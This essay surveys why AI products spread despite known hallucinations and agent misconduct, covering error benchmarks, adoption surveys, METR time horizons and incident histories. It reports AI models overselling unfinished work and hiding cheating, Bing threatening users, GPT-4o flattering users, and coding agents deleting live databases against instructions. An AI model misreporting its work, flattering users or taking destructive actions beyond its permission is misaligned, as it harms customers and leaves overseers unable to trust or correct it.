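Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other examples fit less well. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations because its developers evidently hadn't expected people to talk to it for so long. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Narayanan and Kapoor say these were fortunately not highly consequential applications. But both faults were obvious in hindsight, and two of the world's richest software companies released products with them. If testing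 before release is that patchy, safety depends on developers knowing in advance which uses are consequential.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Automated trading is thought to have played a part, and regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading after a sharp fall. Narayanan and Kapoor take this response as a model for regulating new dangers as they arise. But the curbs came after traders had already handed a highly consequential job to fast, poorly understood software and the market had crashed.

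#### Ways around the speed limit

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, is probably the strongest counterexample among road technologies. Tesla released it in 2015 as a software update to cars people already owned, and told drivers to keep watching the road. By December 2023 it was in about two million American cars, and Tesla had to recall all of them because the system did too little to make drivers pay attention. Federal investigators later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system had apparently played a part.

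Tesla's Autopilot spread to hundreds of times as many cars as Waymo has today, although it was much less capable. Tesla could deploy it so widely because the driver remained responsible for catching its errors. Parasuraman's cockpit experiment showed that people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, but the law treated the driver's attention as a safeguard. A company can therefore avoid a slow approval process by adding a human supervisor, whether or not that person can catch the system's errors.

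Few industries are as cautious as aviation, yet regulators approved the 737 MAX with MCAS, its new flight-control software, and nearly 400 of the aircraft were flying with it less than two years after the model entered service. Boeing had presented the aircraft as a variant of one that regulators already trusted, and had told them too little about how powerful the new software was. Regulators can approve an important change to an existing machine much faster than a new kind of machine.

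The argument also doesn't apply to people who want to cause harm. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, points out that an attacker need not wait for an organisation to adopt a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor use slow adoption mainly to predict AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Their assessment of deliberate misuse depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and on how well society can withstand attacks.

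#### Their position in November 2026

By late 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were warning against too much caution as well as too little. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Bommasani, they still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI transforms society. They now call advanced AI a transformative technology, and expect it to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They treat alignment as one of many defences, and consider society's resilience the most neglected of them.

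Kapoor and colleagues reject the view, held by some people, including many heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will remove every institutional obstacle. They also reject treating existing institutions as fixed and trying to make technology fit them, citing bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans". They agree that clinical trials will delay new medicines however fast AI discovers them, but ask whether drug testing could be quicker.

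This is consistent with their earlier argument, since someone can think that a safety rule slows adoption and that it is a bad rule. But it makes slow adoption a less dependable protection. If people die because caution delays a product that is safer than what it would replace, reformers have a good reason to relax the rules, and manufacturers of less safe products will make the same argument. Somebody then has to decide, for each use of a product, whether its safety record justifies relaxing them. Waymo's record supports letting its cars carry passengers on city streets, but California barred them from freeways, where there is no comparison between that record and human drivers'.

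## The rapid adoption of generative AI despite known errors

California could bar Waymo from freeways because its cars needed a permit. A chatbot needed nobody's permission. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it warned that the program sometimes gave plausible but incorrect answers. Hallucination, in which an AI model presents a false statement as fact, was therefore a known defect from the first day. Use has grown enormously since then, although tests keep finding errors:

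| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users | An error rate published at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | GPT-4 added unsupported claims to 3% of short summaries |
| August 2024 | 200 million | GPT-4o got 61% of hard factual questions wrong |
| March 2025 | 500 million | OpenAI's o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions about people |
| August 2025 | 700 million | GPT-5, when it reasoned first, made a major factual error in 4.8% of answers |
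| November 2026 | 1.2 billion | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinated at a rate of 42% on a new benchmark |

The error rates don't form a trend, because each comes from a different test. The user counts are comparable, but they all come from OpenAI. Roth, in *ChatGPT’s weekly users have doubled in less than a year*, reported the first two, and Willison (2025) quotes the company's head of ChatGPT for the next two. The latest comes from an interview with another OpenAI manager, described in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). OpenAI had hoped to grow even faster, aiming for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

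Independent surveys also show rapid growth. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. They estimate that three years after becoming generally available, personal computers had reached about 20% of people and the internet about 30%. The comparison favors AI because most people already owned a device that could run a chatbot and could try one for free.

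Among British firms with ten or more employees, the share using AI rose from around 12% in September 2023 to around 35% in June 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption* reports that the British Chambers of Commerce found 23% in 2023 and 54% in 2026. *Is your business prepared for when AI gets it wrong?* (Gibson, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business. The figures differ partly because large firms adopt AI more often, and the ONS figure for firms with 250 or more employees was 49%. All three sources cover AI in general, but generative AI is probably the main cause of the steep rise since 2023.

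Many people also pay for ChatGPT. It had more than 50 million individual subscribers in February 2026, according to eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026), and more than 100 million paying users by December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* for the 2026 figure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's sales pace then stayed flat for the two months to the end of November, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. OpenAI has strong competitors, so this pause in growth is poor evidence that customers have lost patience with errors.

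### How researchers measure hallucination

A model's hallucination rate depends heavily on what people ask it and on how researchers count hallucinations. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) mentions studies with rates from roughly 3% to over 50%.

The simplest tests use short factual questions. OpenAI's SimpleQA, published in October 2024, has 4,326 of them, each with a single correct answer. OpenAI picked questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and models must answer from memory. GPT-4o got 38% right and 61% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right and 36% wrong, and declined 35%. GPT-4o gave more correct answers, but Claude gave far fewer wrong ones, so which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Both models are now outdated, but the same problem affects every later comparison.

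The phrase "hallucination rate" can be misleading. The testing company Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model doesn't answer correctly and measures the share it answers wrongly rather than declining to answer. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had a rate of 88% by this measure, but it answered about 54% of the questions correctly, so it was wrong on only about 40% of the whole test. The 42% for Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's current models, comes from the headline of a report that Mills links to. Depending on what the tester divided by, it could mean that the model is wrong on nearly half of all questions or on a tenth of them.

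Models do much better when they are given the facts. The company Vectara asks models to summarise a document without adding anything, then uses another AI model to look for claims that the document doesn't support. GPT-4 added such claims to 3% of summaries in November 2023, and by 2025 some models were below 1%. When Vectara then switched to longer and harder documents, several of the leading models of the time exceeded 10%, though models hadn't become worse at summarising. Because an unsupported claim may still be true, the test measures only faithfulness to the document.

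News questions are difficult for AI assistants, which have to find the right articles and then report them correctly. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. That figure, which newspapers widely quoted, includes answers with missing context or poor sourcing. Major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20% of answers. The study used the free versions, which people were most likely to use, and all of them have since changed.

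Researchers at Stanford reported in 2024 that GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of specific questions about American court cases. In a separate study, they tested two commercial legal research tools that search a database before answering. The LexisNexis tool hallucinated on about 17% of questions and the Thomson Reuters tool on about 33%, although both companies had promoted their tools as avoiding hallucinations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it described the law wrongly or cited a real case that didn't support it. A lawyer who only checked that the cited cases existed would have missed many of these errors.

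None of these tests measures how often people get false answers in ordinary use. OpenAI came closer in August 2025, when it checked answers to prompts like those its users send, with web search turned on. GPT-4o made at least one major factual error in 20.6% of its answers. GPT-5 did so in 11.6%, or 4.8% when it reasoned before answering. OpenAI was evaluating its own models, but the improvement is large. People were also using ChatGPT for many tasks that the harder tests leave out.

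Total errors can still grow while the error rate falls, as deaths did in the early decades of the car. ChatGPT had six times as many weekly users in November 2026 as in August 2024. If each person asked the same number of questions and the share of seriously wrong answers fell from 20.6% to 4.8%, ChatGPT would still give about 40% more of them each week. This calculation is rough, and today's models may well do better than 4.8%. But people also ask more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first.

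### Why the errors persist

Language models first learn from an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that this stage would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true. It compares making a true statement with the easier job of recognising one. Suppose someone uses the model to sort an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. The paper proves that the share of false statements in the model's own output must be at least about twice its error rate at sorting, apart from some correction terms that are usually small. A model that can't tell true from false on some subject will therefore make false statements about it.

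Birthdays are a good example, because no pattern connects a person's name to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Other errors come from a poor method and disappear when the method improves. When the researchers asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. Its successor R1, which spells the word out before answering, reliably got such questions right.

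The theory grew out of earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this work used a peculiar definition of a fact, which was anything in the body of documents the training text comes from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something Wikipedia doesn't contain, even a true discovery. The 2025 result doesn't depend on this definition, because it also applies to hallucination in the ordinary sense.

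After pretraining, developers train the model further, often to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive mainly because of how developers then grade their models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a decent answer that contained a hallucination.

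When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. On a test that awards one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, even a guess that is unlikely to be right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns about 0.003 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero.

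These tiny gains add up over a whole test. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, and would guess right one time in ten on the rest. One leaves the other 40 blank and scores 60, with no false answers. The other guesses all 40, gets 4 right and scores 64, so it tops the leaderboard despite giving 36 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, an answer is worth

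*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. At 75% the penalty is 3 (the paper says 2, but its own formula gives 3). With a penalty of 3, the honest model in the example still scores 60, while the guesser scores 64 − 108, or −44.

The penalty represents how much a wrong answer would harm the user, so a 90% confidence threshold suits someone who loses nine times as much from a wrong answer as she gains from a right one. A test without penalties measures how useful a model is to people who lose nothing from wrong answers.

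OpenAI has published results from its own models showing that ranking them only by correct answers can favor a model that makes more errors. On the SimpleQA benchmark, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest.

The explanation is plausible, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* contains no experiment showing that changing the grading produces a more honest model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already declined a third of SimpleQA's questions in 2024, so a company can teach its model to admit ignorance even if that lowers its score somewhat. Wei Xing, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, has suggested that companies might have a commercial reason not to. He argued that if ChatGPT admitted uncertainty on even 30% of questions, many users would quickly switch to something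 that sounded more confident. If he is right, better tests won't solve the problem, because customers also reward guessing.

### What firms do after a failure

Business surveys find that AI failures are common, but their estimates vary widely. *Human by Design* (2026), by BSI, a British company that writes standards and certifies businesses, reports that 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the past year. Its research included a poll of 1,287 business leaders in nine markets. In another survey, described by Springer Professional, 95% of executives had experienced negative consequences from AI, and 39% reported severe incidents. Paligo's *AI errors hitting business finances and delaying projects globally* (2026) reports that seven in ten respondents encountered materially wrong AI answers or actions at least once a month.

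As in GWI's survey of British business leaders, one embarrassing mistake can be enough for a firm to be counted, so these figures are not failure rates. Some of the organisations behind the surveys also sell remedies, including certification (BSI) and software for managing the documents that AI systems read (Paligo). Still, the surveys show that very many firms know from experience that their AI makes mistakes.

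Companies harmed by AI mistakes have mostly kept using AI. The best evidence is a survey of 1,250 IT leaders and 1,250 other office workers, conducted by the software company GoTo and Workplace Intelligence between November 2025 and January 2026. *AI Mistakes Already Impacting Business, Say IT Leaders* (Mousicos, 2026) describes the results. About a quarter of the IT leaders said that AI mistakes had already affected customers, clients or profits, and 91% worried that a mistake could harm their organisation. Yet nine in ten wanted their company to maintain or increase its spending on AI. Even if all the leaders who disagreed were in the quarter already affected, about 60% of that quarter would still want to maintain or increase spending.

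BSI's *Firms ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025) reports that 62% of leaders expected to invest more in AI, while 32% called it a source of risk or weakness. In BSI's poll a year later, three quarters of organisations had experienced a failure, but more leaders than before described AI as crucial to their growth.

IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) found that 80% of executives in Europe and the Middle East had seen an AI incident reach their board or top managers within a year. Only 40% of those organisations changed their AI policy in response, according to *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026). The survey covered 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees and relied on the executives' own accounts.

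A company may have good reason to leave its AI policy unchanged after a mistake, since the policy may have caught it. Many firms already limit what AI can do by itself. In Bain's *Your AI budget is growing. Your returns aren't. Here's why*, only 7% of companies said they ran fully autonomous agents. But BSI found that just 38% of organisations had any programme for governing AI, so most of the others had no AI policy.

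### Programmers who use AI and distrust it

Programmers are a useful group to study because they took up generative AI early and can often check its work by running it. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, surveys tens of thousands of them every year:

| Year | Use AI tools or plan to | Trust their accuracy | Distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 70% | 42% | 27% |
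| 2024 | 76% | 43% | 31% |
| 2025 | 84% | 33% | 46% |

By 2025, more programmers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools than trusted it, yet about half of professional programmers used them every day. The most common complaint, cited by 66%, was about answers that were almost right, and 45% said that debugging AI-written code took too much time.

Trust may have fallen without the tools getting worse. The programmers who adopted them last were probably more sceptical to begin with, and people may have started giving AI harder jobs. Someone who distrusts AI and tests all her code may still save time by using it, though the survey can't show whether she does.

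### Projects, features and uses that errors stopped

S&P Global Market Intelligence found in 2025 that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. Orgvue's *92% of organizations have invested in AI* (2026) reports that 35% of organisations had seen AI projects fail and 43% had projects stuck in the trial stage. This looks like strong evidence that the market rejects AI that doesn't work.

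But wrong answers are only one reason firms drop AI projects. Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, reports that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals, and a third of Orgvue's respondents said that not understanding how to make AI work was a barrier. A firm can also give up on one project while its staff use AI for many other tasks. These failures show that firms won't pay indefinitely for AI that earns them nothing, but they are much weaker evidence that firms reject profitable AI that is sometimes wrong.

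Errors did stop some products. On 15 November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers. Scientists quickly showed that it wrote confident nonsense and made up references, and Meta took down the public version after three days. ChatGPT came out less than two weeks later with the same defect. Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for finding and summarising research, where an invented reference is a serious failure, whereas OpenAI offered ChatGPT as something to talk to, so people could use it for poems, emails and code, and learn to avoid the jobs it did badly.

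Apple temporarily withdrew a feature that was much less useful to its customers. In late 2024 its phones began using AI to summarize notifications from other companies' apps. One summary, under the BBC's name, falsely said that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and after further mistakes Apple suspended summaries of news apps in January 2025. It brought them back later that year as an optional feature with a warning.

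Phone owners lost little when the news summaries disappeared, since they could still read the original headlines. The errors also damaged the BBC, which had never agreed to the feature and could publicize its complaint worldwide. A student who gets a false date from a chatbot has no such influence. Google had kept a more valuable product in similar circumstances. In May 2024, its AI-written search answers told people to put glue on pizza. Google restricted the feature, fixed some of the causes and then expanded it. By July 2025, it had two billion monthly users.

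Some institutions have restricted the use of generative AI. Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT within a week of the chatbot's release, because too many were wrong but looked right. A few American judges began requiring lawyers to declare whether they had used AI, or to certify that a person had checked its output. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a case in which a claimant's lawyers had cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. The court warned that lawyers who put false material before a court could face contempt proceedings. That August, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, though therapists can still use it for administrative work.

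Most of the rules for lawyers let them use AI but hold them responsible for what it writes. This makes an error more serious for the person best placed to catch it, which should lead lawyers to check more carefully, but it hasn't stopped errors from reaching court. By late 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had more than 500 court cases involving AI hallucinations.

### Tolerance, ignorance or pressure

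The adoption figures alone don't show that people knowingly accept errors. Users might not know about the errors, or someone else might be pushing them to use AI, and each explanation predicts something different.

People don't seem to use AI mainly because they are unaware that it makes mistakes. Programmers have used it more after learning of its errors, and firms that have suffered from errors mostly want to keep spending on it. Lawyers' mistakes also suggest that ignorance doesn't fully explain AI's use. In 2023 a New York lawyer who had filed six invented cases told the judge he hadn't known ChatGPT could make them up. That was believable at the time, but lawyers kept making the same mistake after his case became famous.

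Many people who know that chatbots make mistakes, though, don't know how often they do so on a particular kind of question, or that the answer they are reading is one of them. In a 2025 BBC survey, just over a third of British adults said they trusted AI summaries of the news to be accurate, as did almost half of those under 35. Professional journalists found major inaccuracies in a fifth of the news answers they assessed. A general warning that AI can make mistakes, like the one ChatGPT displays, does little to help readers tell good answers from bad ones.

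Companies adopt AI partly because of pressure from competitors. In Orgvue's survey, 57% of business leaders said they had deployed AI because their competitors had. Orgvue's chief executive, Oliver Shaw, told IT Brief UK that businesses became more cautious in 2025 after learning that AI deployment can go badly wrong, but were rushing in 2026 to deliver results before their competitors did. A firm that copies its rivals hasn't necessarily worked out whether the product's benefits outweigh its failures. It may reasonably guess that its rivals know something, but if they are all relying on the same guess about one another, widespread adoption provides no more evidence of the product's value than the first few adoptions did.

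Pressure from employers can't explain why people use AI at home or pay for it themselves. It also fits badly with BSI's finding that some leaders use AI tools their organisation hasn't approved because the tools help them meet deadlines. Deadlines are a kind of pressure, but these leaders chose to use AI against the rules, presumably because it worked well enough.

Tolerance by users who know about the errors therefore accounts for more of the adoption than either of the other explanations, particularly in private use and programming. It accounts for less where errors are hard to see, as in news and law, and where managers buy AI that other people have to use. The explanation must also cover users who tolerate errors because other people have to deal with them, such as a lawyer who leaves a judge's clerk to check his citations.

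## The release of AI agents after known misconduct

A chatbot's false answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an AI agent acts on its own answers. It sends emails, runs commands or pays bills, often moving on to the next step before anyone has looked, so the same mistake can do much more harm. Companies have nevertheless kept releasing agents after learning that earlier ones misreported their work, deleted customers' data or attacked other people's computers.

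### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to organise a conference, and one failed step ruins the whole job. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all 100 succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step the chance is 90%, and at 95% it is 0.6%. A small improvement in reliability per step, which a chatbot's users would hardly notice, can therefore determine whether an agent is useful.

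This calculation underestimates the success rate of agents that notice their own mistakes. A coding agent can run its program, see it crash and try again. If it fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step has the same effect as one of 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that every job is equally risky. If the error rate per step is zero for half of all jobs and 2% for the other half, the average is still 1%, but the agent completes 57% of jobs instead of 37%.

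Some steps can't be corrected afterwards, however. Nobody can unsend an email, and an agent that misreads its instructions at the first step of a 100-step task may carry out the other 99 steps perfectly and still do the wrong job.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model should complete half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The model usually works several times faster.

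METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the method. METR had about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which would take a person anything from a second to more than 20 hours. Each model typically tried each task eight times. METR then fitted a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

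where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate *p* is

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, succeeds half the time on tasks about 12 hours long and 80% of the time on tasks just over one hour long. Anyone who needs the higher success rate therefore has to give it tasks about a tenth as long.

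Horizons have grown quickly since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that they were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The table shows what these figures would mean for people who need a higher success rate:

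| Chance of success | Claude Opus 4.6 | A model with a 27-hour horizon and an equally steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | Just over 1 hour | About 2.5 hours |
| 90% | About a quarter of an hour | About 40 minutes |
| 99% | Less than half a minute | Less than a minute |

Only the 50% figures and the 80% figure for Opus 4.6 are METR's estimates. The others come from applying the formula to these, and the bottom row is very unreliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation publishes no 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

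The fitted curve can also lower a model's score when its performance improves, which should not happen. When METR recalculated the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper.

If errors built up at a constant rate, as in the conference example, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or nearly four hours for Opus 4.6. The real figure is much lower, partly because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

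Others have checked METR's analysis and mostly confirmed the trend, though not the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

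#### Real work is harder

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes a new test in which METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its staff could use. The staff judged none of the evaluations good enough, although Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how the company's own researchers use agents, found a similar gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a finished model. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work,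 and none met the standard it expects of employees.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart, he says, gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is uncertain because METR had not measured those models itself, and some of the tasks that employees set may have been impossible. But even if he is wrong by a factor of five, a buyer who relied on the chart would expect far too much.

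### Measuring reliability separately from ability

Two agents that succeed equally often can be very different to work with. Suppose one agent always completes the same 80% of its tasks and always fails the rest, while another has an 80% chance of completing any given task. The first agent's owner can learn which tasks not to give it, but the second's has to check everything. If the second agent runs a job every weeknight, the job will succeed on all five nights in only about one week out of three.

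*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures this difference with a consistency score. An agent that succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task scores (2*p* − 1)² for that task, and its overall score is the average across all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36. Consistency is one of twelve measures, which also cover how well an agent performs with faulty tools or reworded instructions, how well it predicts its own errors, and how often and how badly it breaks rules.

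The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, by running each one five times on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. The newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Agents coped well when a tool stopped working, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded a request. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones.

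In the customer service tasks, however, the most recent models broke rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, much less often than older models did. Most of the remaining violations were mild, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers kept the rule-following score out of their overall average so that an agent's usual dependability couldn't offset a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic, and recommends examining everything an agent does during a task. For example, an agent could read the whole payroll while producing a correct invoice, and checking only the invoice would not reveal it.

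These results help explain which agents have spread. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* says that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers review their output before it takes effect. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a useful assistant, but it shouldn't handle refunds unsupervised. However, the two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and a high score doesn't rule out misaligned behaviour.

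### Agents that oversell their work

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes agents that were often not honest about their failures. It draws mainly on its author's experience of giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult tasks to do without supervision. The models often stopped early and claimed to have finished. They tended to skip the hardest parts, then list everything they had done in a way that implied the job was complete. On very hard tasks, they quite often cheated and didn't make this clear. Yet if the author asked whether a model had followed all of its instructions, it would usually admit at once that it hadn't.

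Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but not enough. The reviewer preferred some of the runs that cheated because they looked better, even though they had achieved less. A customer would probably make the same mistake, so an agent that exaggerates its success may attract customers, whereas crashes put them off.

The essay's author suspects that training rewarded the models for seeming to succeed at tasks that were hard to grade. The author saw no clear and deliberate lies, and does not accuse the models of sabotage or of having a coherent hidden goal. The evidence is one person's impression of unusually demanding work, and the author says ordinary programming probably causes fewer of these problems. In some of the examples, it is also hard to tell whether a model was dishonest or just not good enough.

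Redwood's author thought that Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, made both models sound much better behaved than they were in use. This could be because the author used them in unusual ways, or because Anthropic paid too much attention to its own tests or had a commercial reason to play down problems. The author still used the models, and Opus 4.6 helped write the essay more than AI had helped with most of the author's earlier work.

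The author gave about a 70% chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But the author expected similar behaviour to persist in work that even experts find hard to check, because companies have the strongest incentive to fix what customers notice.

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it said that they took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, made these omissions much rarer. OpenAI thus released the models with a known defect and a partial patch, as software companies have done for decades.

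### Misconduct in public use

Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. Within days the chatbot had threatened some users, and it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and he should leave his wife. Microsoft had some warning, because during an earlier test the previous November, a user had complained on one of its forums about similar behaviour. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. It began to relax the limit four days later, and in May it opened the chatbot to everyone without a waiting list.

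Limiting the length of conversations was a crude fix because it kept users from triggering the fault without removing it. It was probably adequate for Bing, which could search the web and write unpleasant messages but do little else. An agent with access to somebody's bank account could do more harm if it were allowed to behave like that for ten days.

OpenAI acted faster in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. The model praised terrible business ideas and reportedly encouraged a user who had stopped taking medication. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. It then published an unusually frank account of what had gone wrong. Before the release, some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and the users who tried the new version seemed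 to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases.

OpenAI had started to train GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers, and it thought that this had weakened the training that kept flattery in check. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. It restored an earlier version, not the flattering update it had withdrawn, and many of these users missed the model's warmth more than its praise. Still, the episode gives little reason to expect that customers will reliably reject a model for telling them what they want to hear.

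On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI deleted posts, and on 9 July it released its next model, Grok 4. A few days later it apologised and blamed new instructions that had been active for 16 hours. On 14 July the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic and Google.

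The Pentagon had presumably been planning the contract for months, so the decision to go ahead shows only that the posts weren't enough to stop it. xAI corrected the instructions quickly. But Grok had already caused a scandal in May by raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI had promised then to monitor it around the clock. In January 2026, while several governments were investigating Grok for making sexualised images of real people, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said it would soon run on the Pentagon's networks.

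#### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive apologised and said this should never be possible, and the company separated customers' live databases from the copies that agents work on. Two months later investors put $250 million into Replit at a valuation of $3 billion.

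PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, had a similar incident with a different agent in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds while working on a routine task. Rental firms had to reconstruct bookings from emails and payment records. Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered the data and changed its service so that such deletions no longer take effect immediately.

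Both deletions resemble what Anthropic calls overeagerness, in which an agent does things it shouldn't to finish its task. Neither looks like an attempt to harm anyone. Replit's correction was good, but it protected only Replit's customers. A software company can send a patch to everyone who has a faulty program, but every company that gives an agent access to something valuable has to learn the lesson of another agent's accident. In this case, some companies still hadn't learned it nine months later.

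### Misconduct in tests

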